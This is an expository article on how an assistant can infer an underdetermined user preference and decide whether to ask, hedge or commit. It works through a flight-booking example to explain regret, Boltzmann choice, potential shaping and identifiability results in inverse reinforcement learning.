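# Whether to hedge, ask or commit when a user's preference is underdetermined

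## Three responses to an unclear preference

A preference is underdetermined when the evidence about what a person wants fits more than one possible preference. Economists and computer scientists study this problem under several names, including preference elicitation and reward learning. An assistant, whether a travel agent, a household robot or a language model, can respond in three ways. It can commit to the single answer that is best on its current beliefs. It can hedge, either with a compromise answer that does tolerably well whatever the person wants, or with a slate, a short list of options from which the person picks. Or it can ask a clarifying question before answering.

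Suppose an assistant books flights for a user. On each earlier trip, the user took the cheapest flight, which was also the shortest. Those bookings are equally consistent with a user who cares about price (hypothesis P) and one who cares about duration (hypothesis D). On the next trip, flight A is cheap but slow, flight B is fast but expensive, and flight C is in between on both.

| Flight | Utility under P | Utility under D | Regret under P | Regret under D |
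|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cheap, slow) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B (fast, dear) | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| C (middling) | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

A utility function gives each option a number, which is higher the better the option serves one person's wants. Each column of the table shows one hypothesis about the user's preferences as a utility function. Regret is the utility of the best option for that user minus the utility of the option chosen. For a user who cares mainly about price, flight A is the best option, with a utility of 10, and flight B has a utility of 2, so booking flight B gives a regret of 8.

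The assistant gives P probability p and D probability 1 − p. A flight's expected utility is its average utility, weighted by those probabilities. This is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, for A, 10 − 8p for B, and 7 for C regardless of p.

At p = 0.7, flight A has an expected utility of 7.6, against 7 for C and 4.4 for B, so an assistant that commits will book A. If its probability is right, seven in ten such users get the flight they prefer, and the other three get 8 points less than they would have from B. At p = 0.5, A and B both have an expected utility of 6, and C, the compromise, has 7, although it is only the second choice of either kind of user. Committing and compromising then lead to the same booking.

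With a slate, the assistant shows A and B side by side, with fares and times, and the user picks. With a question, it asks whether a lower fare matters more than a shorter trip, then books. A user who knows which they prefer gets 10 either way. Judged by the table alone, both responses therefore beat booking A or B without checking, unless p is 0 or 1. The table omits their drawbacks, which are that the user has to read and compare the options, or stop and reply, and may do either carelessly.

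### When the uncertainty matters

Suppose the airline adds a fourth flight, as cheap as A and as quick as B, worth 10 under both hypotheses. The assistant can book it without asking, even though it has learned nothing new about the user and p is unchanged. Its uncertainty is no longer pivotal, because uncertainty is pivotal only when no single action is best under every remaining hypothesis. Whether that is the case depends on the available options as much as on the user.

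*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group choosing an apartment when one comparison between preferences is left open. If the same apartment is best either way, the assistant doesn't need to ask, and the paper bases its test of language models on whether such a shared action exists. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about machines that learn goals from data. Ambiguity does no harm if every goal compatible with the data leads to the same outcome. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details removed, also separates outcome-critical gaps from benign ones.

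Pivotal uncertainty is not enough to justify a question. At p = 0.99, the uncertainty is pivotal because the best flight still differs between P and D. But booking A loses only 0.08 on average (a regret of 8, one time in a hundred), and even a slight interruption could be worse for the user than that.

### Other ways a request can be unclear

A request can also be unclear because a fact is missing, even when the user's preference is clear. A user might ask for the cheapest flight that lands before a meeting without saying when the meeting starts. The assistant may be able to find the time in a calendar without asking. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "underspecified" for this case, where the problem is clear but something needed to solve it is missing. The paper points out that such a gap is hard to notice, because a model can silently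 assume a value and produce a confident answer. Most other authors also use the word for missing preferences.

An ambiguous word is a different problem. A user who asks for a flight to San José knows which city they mean, but there is one in California and one in Costa Rica. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a real question in a standard test set. "Championship" could refer to more than one competition, and the question also leaves open what counts as rich and in which year. The user can settle this kind of ambiguity in a single reply because they already know what they mean.

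A user who is asked about a preference may not have formed one yet. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) distinguishes a settled intention expressed in ambiguous words from an intention that has not yet formed. In its invented example, a manager asks a colleague to look into a client's account, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this was not what was needed but cannot say what was, and over two more exchanges asks first for a call to the client and then for a short summary. Better wording of the first request would not have helped, because the manager did not yet know what they wanted. A traveller who has never had to choose between saving money and saving time may not know either, and a question about the trade-off could then produce a guess or no answer.

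Some requests can't be satisfied. If no direct flight on Friday evening is within the user's price limit, knowing whether P or D is true doesn't help the assistant. Li and colleagues hold that it should instead propose the least disruptive change to the constraints that the user permits, such as a Saturday departure. In practice, the user's preferences often matter again at this point, because only the user can say whether a later day is worse than a higher fare.

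Still other requests rest on a false premise, such as a seat change on a booking that does not exist, or are beyond what the assistant can do. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a set of questions that a household robot should decline to answer, along with unclear references, unavailable information and matters of taste. Human participants found matters of taste the hardest to recognise, declining to answer 75% of those questions, compared with 89% to 99% of the other kinds.

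Sorting requests this way is useful because different kinds call for different responses. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen instructions for robots, advises that a robot should seldom ask about things that common sense settles, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, and should always ask about preferences. Always asking about preferences goes too far, because the flight assistant would then interrupt its user even when the fourth flight was on sale.

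### How common unclear requests are

In September 2026, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar reported in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that more than 75% of 500 real questions to ChatGPT were underspecified. They drew the questions at random from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, after keeping only harmless English questions of 15 to 100 characters put to GPT-4 models. They used GPT-4o to label whether each question lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. The length limit favours short questions, so the share among all requests is probably lower.

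The share of queries that count as underspecified also depends heavily on the definition. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) counted only severe gaps and found them in a little over 23% of 600 queries. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o sorted 3,580 queries from benchmark datasets into overlapping types and labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and only 2% as ambiguous in wording.

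None of these figures isolates missing preferences. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) come closer. They collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who used an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They then picked out 176 queries to which the researcher had added information after seeing a first answer. A third of the additions included a preference about the answer, such as a criterion for comparison or a format. Limits of scope (45%) and technical terms (37%) were missing more often. Since every query had already needed a second attempt, these shares describe what people leave out when a request goes wrong and can't be used as rates for requests in general.

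### From choices to probabilities

To estimate p, the assistant starts with a prior, its probability for P before it looks at this user's record. It could use the share of price-minded travellers among its other customers. It then uses the record to update the prior to a posterior. Under Bayes' rule, each booking multiplies the odds of P against D by how many times more likely that booking is under P than under D. When one flight was both cheapest and shortest, either kind of user would probably have taken it, so the multiplier is close to 1 and the posterior stays near the prior.

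A booking that divides the hypotheses needs a choice model, a rule that turns utilities into probabilities of choosing. The crudest rule is that people always take their best option. Under it, one purchase of a slow, cheap flight over a fast, dear one would rule out D for good, even if the user had misread the timetable. Boltzmann choice allows for mistakes:

probability of choosing option i = exp(β × utility of i) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

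The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the formula approaches the crude rule. With only two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces this model back to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. Developers now use it to train language models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. The probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding 5 to every number in a column of the flight table would not change them.

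Suppose the user once chose the cheaper of two flights like A and B. With β = 0.25, the 8-point gap gives that choice a probability of 0.88 under P and 0.12 under D, a ratio of about 7.4. A prior of 0.5 on P becomes a posterior of 0.88, and a prior of 0.3 becomes 0.76. With β = 1, the same booking would raise a prior of 0.5 above 0.999. The assistant's confidence therefore depends on an assumption about how carefully people choose, which it can't check from the booking alone.

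Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the formula to many other behaviours. They treat giving a spoken instruction, pushing a robot's arm to correct it, or switching the robot off as a choice from a set of things the person could have done. The observer often has to guess that set, and they warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. For example, if the fast flight had sold out before the user looked, buying the slow one isn't evidence that the user wanted to save money.

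The formula has known faults even when the set is right. It keeps the odds between two options fixed regardless of the other options. If an exact copy of flight A is added to a choice between A and B, then at β = 0.25 the probability that a duration-minded user takes B drops from 0.88 to 0.79, though nothing that user cares about has changed. No set of utilities can reproduce circular preferences, where someone tends to choose A over C, C over B and B over A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) contains a broader objection, that random error around a best choice does not cover all the ways people fail to act in their own interest. The formula is good enough for the flight example, provided the assistant treats its posterior as an estimate.

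### Decisions in sequence

Booking a flight is a single decision, but much of the theory of inferring what people want from their behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, deals with long runs of decisions. Skalse and colleagues give standard definitions of its terms. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state and for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from state s, by action a, to state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward.

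For a traveller on a journey with several connections, the state might record the place, the hour and the money spent so far, and the actions would be the tickets on sale there. If the traveller cares about price, the reward function subtracts points for every euro spent. If they care about duration, it subtracts points for every hour. The reward function scores options as a column in the flight table does, but over many steps. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of which tickets the traveller bought at each stop and tries to infer the reward function, R.

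## Why observed behaviour fits more than one reward function

If the user always takes the best flight, a thousand bookings of flights that were both the cheapest and the shortest would not help the assistant tell P from D any better than three would, because every booking fits both hypotheses. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would single it out, so the user's reward function is not identifiable from bookings like these.

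Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this obstacle degeneracy, meaning that many different reward functions would each make the observed policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning to 1964, when Kalman asked whether someone who sees only the best way to control a system can work out the costs that the controller is minimising. Economists asked much the same question about utility functions in the 1970s.

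The simplest case is a constant reward. Suppose the traveller gets 1 point at every step. At γ = 0.9, every journey then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Since all policies earn the same total, every policy is optimal, and the constant reward fits any record of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh's lecture slides on Ng and Russell's paper, derives the general test for rewards that depend only on the current state. An action is optimal if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as the states that any other action leads to. Under a constant reward, every state is worth 10, so every action passes this test.

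An observer can rule out constant rewards by assuming that the person would sometimes have taken any action that was equally good. Other odd reward functions still fit the behaviour. Cao and colleagues mention one that rewards only the action the person took in each state. If it gives 1 point for that action and 0 for any other, the observed policy is the only optimal one. But this function only restates what the person did, so it doesn't help an assistant judge a flight the user has never been offered.

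### Potential shaping

More realistic alternatives come from moving reward between steps. Engineers who train an agent often add extra rewards for progress, so that it learns faster, and they need to know which additions are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their method uses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number. The new reward is

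R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step the person receives the discounted potential of the state they enter and pays the potential of the state they leave.

A traveller moves between two cities, s1 and s2, and can stay or fly each day. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 5. Flying from s1 to s2 adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 to the reward, and flying back adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. The return flight comes one step later, so its −5 is discounted to 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, and the round trip adds nothing in total.

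A traveller who starts in s2 loses 5 points under every plan. Flying to s1 at once and remaining there loses all 5 immediately. Staying in s2 forever loses 0.5 a day, because 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and these daily losses, discounted at 0.9, also add up to 5.

The same cancellation happens on any path. If the traveller passes through states x0, x1, x2, …, the first step adds γΦ(x1) − Φ(x0). The second adds γΦ(x2) − Φ(x1), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(x2) − γΦ(x1). The two γΦ(x1) terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state except the last. After n steps only γⁿΦ(xn) − Φ(x0) is left, and γⁿΦ(xn) shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. Every path from x0 therefore changes in value by −Φ(x0), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

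If an engineer added the 4.5 for reaching s2 but forgot the penalty for leaving, each round trip would earn a bonus, and the agent might fly in circles to collect it. Ng, Harada and Russell trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to additions that do not come from a potential. They also prove that the only changes safe in every environment are additions that come from a potential and multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

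The property that helps the engineer also makes it harder for an observer to infer rewards from behaviour. A traveller who goes back and forth between the cities may care nothing for either flight, or may enjoy arriving in s2 by 4.5 points and hate leaving it by 5. The traveller behaves identically in both cases, however long the assistant watches. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which the potential is the same in every state. For example, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point to each step.

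### Redistribution over outcomes

Reward can also move between the possible outcomes of a single action. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. It changes R(s, a, s′) for different next states s′ but keeps the expected reward for each state and action the same.

Suppose a ticket has a tight connection that passengers make half the time. Those who miss it spend the night in a hotel at the airline's expense. Reward function K gives 10 points for making the connection and 0 for missing it. Reward function H, for a traveller who likes hotels and is in no hurry, gives 0 for making it and 10 for missing it. If nothing after the trip matters, the connecting ticket is worth 5 on average under both functions. A direct ticket is worth 4 under both, so both travellers prefer the connecting ticket. A noisy chooser with K would pick the direct ticket exactly as often as one with H.

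Observed behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for an outcome that can't happen, because that reward has zero weight in the expected reward. If the airline never upgrades anyone on this route, the user's bookings on it can't show how much they would enjoy an upgrade.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues put these cases into one framework. They treat a data source as a function f that takes the person's true reward function and returns the data an observer would see, in unlimited supply. If f(R1) = f(R2), the observer cannot distinguish R1 from R2 using that source. At most, the observer can learn which set of reward functions would produce the same data as the true one. An assistant's use of the reward function is another function, g, which might return the best policy. The data are good enough for that use if any two reward functions with the same value of f also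 have the same value of g.

Many reward functions fit the behaviour of a person who always acts optimally. Skalse and colleagues assume that such a person sometimes takes every action that ties for best, which excludes the constant reward unless all actions really are equally good. R2 then fits the same behaviour as R1 if some function Ψ, which gives a value to each state, makes the average of R2(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equal to Ψ(s) for actions that are optimal under R1 and lower than Ψ(s), by any amount, for all other actions. In the flight example, a price-minded user who always books A has utilities of 10 for A, 7 for C and 2 for B. A user with utilities of 10 for A, 2 for C and 7 for B would have the same booking record.

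A Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes give information about the reward. In a sequence of decisions, this person chooses by the formula given earlier for single choices, except that the utility of an action now includes the discounted value of the best continuation. The person makes more mistakes when the gap in utility between two actions is small. An observer who knows β and the exact choice frequencies can therefore recover the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is also undetermined. By contrast, a person who always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not how much worse the others are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this contrast in similar terms.

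An assistant can also ask people to compare trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what happened. Skalse and colleagues consider a noisy judge who compares fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment worth 0. If the judge prefers the step with probability q, the step's reward is log(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ β, or about 8 points when β = 0.25 and q = 0.88. Repeating this for every possible step recovers the whole reward function, apart from rewards for steps that can't occur. If the judge compares only complete trajectories from a starting state, the comparisons can't rule out some potential shaping, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward changes no comparison.

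Unlike bookings, comparisons can separate K from H, because the judge sees how each trip turned out. Someone with K prefers the trip on which they made the connection, and someone with H prefers the one with the hotel.

Perfectly consistent judges reveal less about the reward function than noisy ones. A judge who never errs picks the better trajectory whether it is better by 1 point or by 8. Under K, such a judge ranks making the connection (10) first, the direct flight (4) second and missing the connection (0) last. The ranking would be the same if the direct flight were worth 9. But the connecting ticket, worth 5 on average, is better than a direct flight worth 4 and worse than one worth 9.

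| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect | What the data settle in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of a person who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | The best policy, but seldom the ranking of the rest |
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
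| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only changes to rewards for impossible steps | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, and changes to unreachable steps | The ranking of all policies |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero | Sometimes not even the best policy |

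Skalse and colleagues point out that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form and on the judge seeing each pair many times. It is also hard to ask a real person to compare a single step with nothing at all. The results for choices also depend on an accurate model of the chooser, and people seldom fit one perfectly.

### A formula for every reward that fits

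For one common model of noisy choice, Cao and colleagues give a formula for the whole class. The model assumes that a person maximises their total reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Entropy measures the variety, and a number λ sets the size of the bonus. At λ = 0 the person simply takes the best action, and larger values bring the choices closer to random, so λ plays the part of 1 ÷ β. Let π(a | s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that the action leads to state s′. The rewards that fit are then exactly those of the form

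R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function that gives a number to each state. Each choice of v produces one reward function. Under that reward function the person's best policy is the observed one, and v(s) is the total they can expect from state s onwards, including the bonus for variety.

The easiest case to check is a booking with nothing after it, because the last term disappears. With β = 0.25, λ is 4. A price-minded user choosing between A and B takes A with probability 0.88 and B with probability 0.12. Multiplying the natural logarithm of each probability by λ gives about −0.5 for A and −8.5 for B. Setting v to 10.5 gives 10 and 2, the utilities in the flight table. Setting v to 0 or 100 would fit the choices just as well, since only the 8-point difference affects them.

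A longer problem with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 30 unknown rewards. The observer sees 30 probabilities, but those in each state must add up to 1, so only 20 are independent. That leaves 10 free numbers, the values of v for each state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same family of rewards and picks one by a least-squares rule. The rule makes the answer unique, but it adds no evidence about which reward in the family the person actually has.

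Someone who often flies through Frankfurt may like the airport or may like the places it connects to. Setting the free numbers v to 0 everywhere attributes the choice entirely to the immediate step, as if the traveller never looked ahead. Other values of v attribute more of it to what comes later. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume the person is short-sighted in this way. We can't tell from the choices alone whether that assumption is right.

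### When the ambiguity matters

An assistant that plans for the same traveller in the same environment can often ignore this ambiguity. Suppose the true reward in the two-city example is 1 point for each day that ends in s2. From s2, staying for good is worth 10, and moving to s1 for good is worth 0. An assistant that had learned the shaped reward instead would calculate 5 for staying and −5 for moving. It would still recommend staying, and correctly find it better by 10 points.

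*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general result for Boltzmann-rational behaviour and for the entropy model: any reward function that fits the observed policy ranks all policies in that environment the same way the true one does. If the person always acts optimally, the reward functions that fit are only guaranteed to agree on which policies are best. That is enough while flight A is on sale. If A sells out, the assistant has to choose between B and C, and a record of the person always choosing A doesn't show which of the two they prefer.

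This ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose the airport reschedules its flights, so that passengers now make the tight connection 90% of the time. The connecting ticket rises to 9 points under K and falls to 1 under H, while the direct ticket stays at 4. A traveller with K should still take the connection, but one with H should switch to the direct ticket. Past bookings fit both travellers as well as before, but the right ticket now depends on which reward function the user has. More bookings under the old timetable could not settle that, but asking how the user feels about a night in a hotel probably could.

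H is a mild case. Let a be the reward for making the connection and b the reward for missing it. The old bookings require only that 0.5a + 0.5b = 5. Under the new timetable, the ticket's value is 0.9a + 0.1b, and we can choose a and b to give it any value while still fitting the old bookings. For example, a = −126.25 and b = 136.25 give a value of −100. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, and any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives that average.

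Skalse and Abate show that after even a slight change in the transition probabilities, reward functions that fit the same behaviour can disagree as much as any two reward functions can. In their example, an agent moves on a grid where it sometimes slips diagonally. Two reward functions both favour moving right while the floor is slippery, but once the slipping stops, one favours right and the other left.

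Potential shaping can cause a similar failure when the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping on the way. Suppose the direct route is worth 2 points and the route with a stop is worth 0. Now add 9 points for reaching the stop and subtract 10 for leaving it. At γ = 0.9, the later −10 counts as −9, so the two adjustments cancel and the direct route remains better. If an assistant uses the same rewards to plan for someone less patient, with γ = 0.5, the −10 counts as only −5. The route with a stop is then worth 4, and the assistant recommends it. With larger adjustments, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.89 would be enough to reverse the recommendation.

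The two kinds of ambiguity are harmless under different conditions. Potential shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities if the discount factor stays the same and the reward can depend on the next state. S′-redistribution is harmless under any discount factor if the transition probabilities stay the same.

These are worst-case results, and few people would value a missed connection at 136 points. An assistant that gives such preferences a low prior probability can often make a sensible guess where the theorems offer no guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that their framework can accommodate such assumptions, for example that the true reward function is simple. Skalse and colleagues point out that S′-redistribution also disappears if the reward can't depend on the next state. That restriction would suit flights poorly, because travellers care whether they make the connection.

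Other research looks for conditions under which a learned reward does carry over. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true one under every set of transition probabilities in some range. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for a reward learned from a single person to transfer when those probabilities change slightly. For larger changes, it relies on observing people in sufficiently different environments. Collecting such observations takes a lot of resources, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the environments so that fewer observations are needed.

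How much the ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the assistant is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between imitating a person and understanding what the person wants. For imitation, any reward function that reproduces the behaviour will do. Cao and colleagues compare the harder task of understanding to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns in their past decisions are a poor guide to what they will do under a new policy. Booking the same trip every week is close to imitation, but an assistant planning a user's first trip to a new continent needs to know the preferences behind the earlier bookings.

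### What a short record adds

Everything so far assumes unlimited data. A real assistant has only a handful of bookings, which fit many more reward functions. Unlike the ambiguity described above, this extra uncertainty shrinks as the user makes more choices of the same kind.

The formula from Cao and colleagues uses the person's true policy, which an observer has to estimate. The obvious estimate of π(a | s) is the share of visits to state s on which the person took action a. That share approaches the true probability as the number of visits grows, but a travel assistant may have observed only four.

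Suppose the price-minded user, with β = 0.25, chooses four times between flights like A and B. They take the cheap flight all four times with probability 0.60, and exactly three times with probability 0.33. If they take it three times, the estimated share is 0.75 and the formula gives a gap of 4.4 points, little more than half the true gap of 8. If they take it all four times, the estimated share is 1 and the formula gives an infinite gap. Even with a hundred choices, the estimated gap would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

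A short record also misses many situations. People whose choices are noisy eventually try every option they can reach, but that can take far longer than any real booking history. People who always choose well may never enter some states, however long the record. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states are then almost unconstrained, as long as they don't make the states worth entering. If the user has never flown through Frankfurt, the assistant can't tell which onward flight they would choose from there. It can infer only that, if the user chose well, nothing beyond Frankfurt was good enough to justify the detour.

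## What extra data and assumptions can settle

User K wants to make a tight connection, while user H would rather miss it and sleep in a hotel. They book the same tickets as long as passengers make the connection half the time, but book different ones once a new timetable changes those odds. An assistant that observes one user under both timetables can therefore tell whether that user is K or H.

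Let a and b again be the rewards for making and missing the connection, and keep the direct ticket at 4 points. With β = 0.25, suppose the user takes the connecting ticket on 56% of trips under the old timetable. That rate corresponds to a 1-point advantage over the direct ticket, so 0.5a + 0.5b = 5. Under the new timetable, where passengers make the connection 90% of the time, the rate rises to 78%, which corresponds to a 5-point advantage, so 0.9a + 0.1b = 9. Each equation alone has infinitely many solutions, but the only solution to both is a = 10 and b = 0, which is K.

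A change in a traveller's patience can also reveal shaping. The shaping that adds 9 points for reaching a stop and subtracts 10 for leaving it has no effect on choices at γ = 0.9 but does at γ = 0.5, so watching the traveller at both discount factors would reveal it.

### Two environments

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for the entropy model of noisy choice. Under that model, one observed policy leaves a free number v(s) for every state. Two policies that serve the same reward function must give the same R(s, a), so

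λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

where each sum runs over the next states s′. The observer knows everything here except v₁ and v₂. With 10 states and 3 actions, that makes 30 equations in 20 unknowns.

Whether the equations determine the reward function depends on how much the environments differ. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equations without their log terms hold only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. In that case, the two policies determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of potential shaping. The reward function cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce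 the same new reward function.

The condition is hard to check by hand, but *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an equivalent test that a computer can run. The coefficients of v₁ and v₂ form a matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of that matrix (its number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states, so 19 for 10 states. The paper reports that all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states each passed. The "experts" in the title can be one person in different surroundings, such as a traveller whose fares and timetables change, provided that the person's wants stay the same.

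Passing the test is not enough if the environments are nearly alike. If the chance of making the connection had risen only from 50% to 51%, the second equation would have been 0.51a + 0.49b = 5.1. An error of 0.1 in the 5.1 would change the inferred a − b by 10 points, enough to make K look indifferent to missing the connection. With a rise to 90%, the same error changes a − b by only 0.25.

Some features of a reward function can't be identified, however many environments the assistant sees. Suppose the user enjoys sunny days, and nothing they do affects the weather. Sunshine then adds the same expected amount to every plan, so the user's bookings can't reveal that they enjoy it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* proves that such a variable, which it calls exogenous, always prevents full identification. Not knowing this preference does no harm until the user can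 choose between sunny and rainy destinations.

The paper therefore gives a weaker condition, under which every reward function that fits the observed environments leads to the best policy in a new one. In a simulated grid with changing winds, observations under four wind patterns were enough to plan for any other pattern, although the reward remained unidentified. Restricting the form of the reward also helps. In a model of company investment, data from two environments did not identify the reward, but assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities made it fully identifiable. A travel assistant makes a similar assumption if it treats utility as a weighted sum of fare and hours.

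### Trips with a fixed end

One environment can be enough if the observer knows when the trip ends. On an endless trip, potential shaping goes undetected because the leftover term γⁿΦ(xₙ) shrinks to zero. On a three-day trip between the two cities, with γ = 0.9, Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 5, that term is 0.729 × 5, or about 3.6 points, if the trip ends in s2 and zero if it ends in s1. A noisy chooser with the shaped reward would therefore end in s2 more often than one with the unshaped reward.

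But if the traveller has to fly every day, every three-day trip from s1 ends in s2. All trips then gain the same 3.6 points, so the shaping is again undetectable.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) generalise this in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the entropy model, actions whose outcomes are certain, rewards that do not change over time, and an environment where the person can get from any situation to any other. Behaviour on long enough trips then reveals the reward up to a constant exactly when the lengths of the possible round trips have no common divisor above 1. If a person must fly between two cities every day, every round trip takes an even number of days, so the condition fails. Letting the person stay put for a day is enough to meet it. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse likes to build a maze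 where the mouse can stand still.

Cao and colleagues extend the result to actions with uncertain outcomes, under extra conditions on how varied the actions' effects are. Some such condition is necessary, because Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a random state, so a person who prefers one state behaves just like a person with no preference.

### Choosing the environments

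So far the observer has had no choice of environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can set up any environment and watch a person who always acts optimally. They assume that rewards depend only on the state.

The method begins with direct choices between pairs of states. The learner can test many pairs in one experiment, and each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, so ten experiments are enough for about a thousand states. The learner finds the worst state the same way, then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst.

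In the flight example, suppose a price-minded user is offered either flight C for certain or a gamble that gives flight A with probability q and flight B otherwise. On a scale from 0 for B to 1 for A, C is at (7 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.625, so the user takes C when q is below 0.625 and the gamble when q is above it. Offers at q = 0.5 and q = 0.75 place C between those values, and each further offer halves the interval, so seven offers locate C to within 0.01. The user's choices between flights and gambles show how much better one flight is than another, which a perfectly consistent person's ordinary choices do not. The learner can run all these searches at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d ÷ ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy.

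Even this learner can't determine the zero point or the unit of the scale, since neither affects any choice. It also can't rule out that the person is indifferent to everything and happened to act this way. Amin and Singh call these gaps representational and regard them as superficial. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the learner can also recover the unit if it can add known rewards of its own, which leaves only the zero point undetermined.

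Few learners can build any environment they want, so Amin and Singh also tested one that could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points to the simulated agent, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged some square by more than 5 points. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97.

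### Wants and mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call this link a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

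Any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For a user who always books flight A, the paper's three degenerate splits look like this:

| Assumed planner | Assumed reward |
|---|---|
| Books A whatever the user wants | 0 for every flight |
| Takes the flight with the highest immediate reward | 1 for A, 0 for the others |
| Takes the flight with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for A, 0 for the others |

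Watching the user in more environments doesn't help, because each planner can cover every environment.

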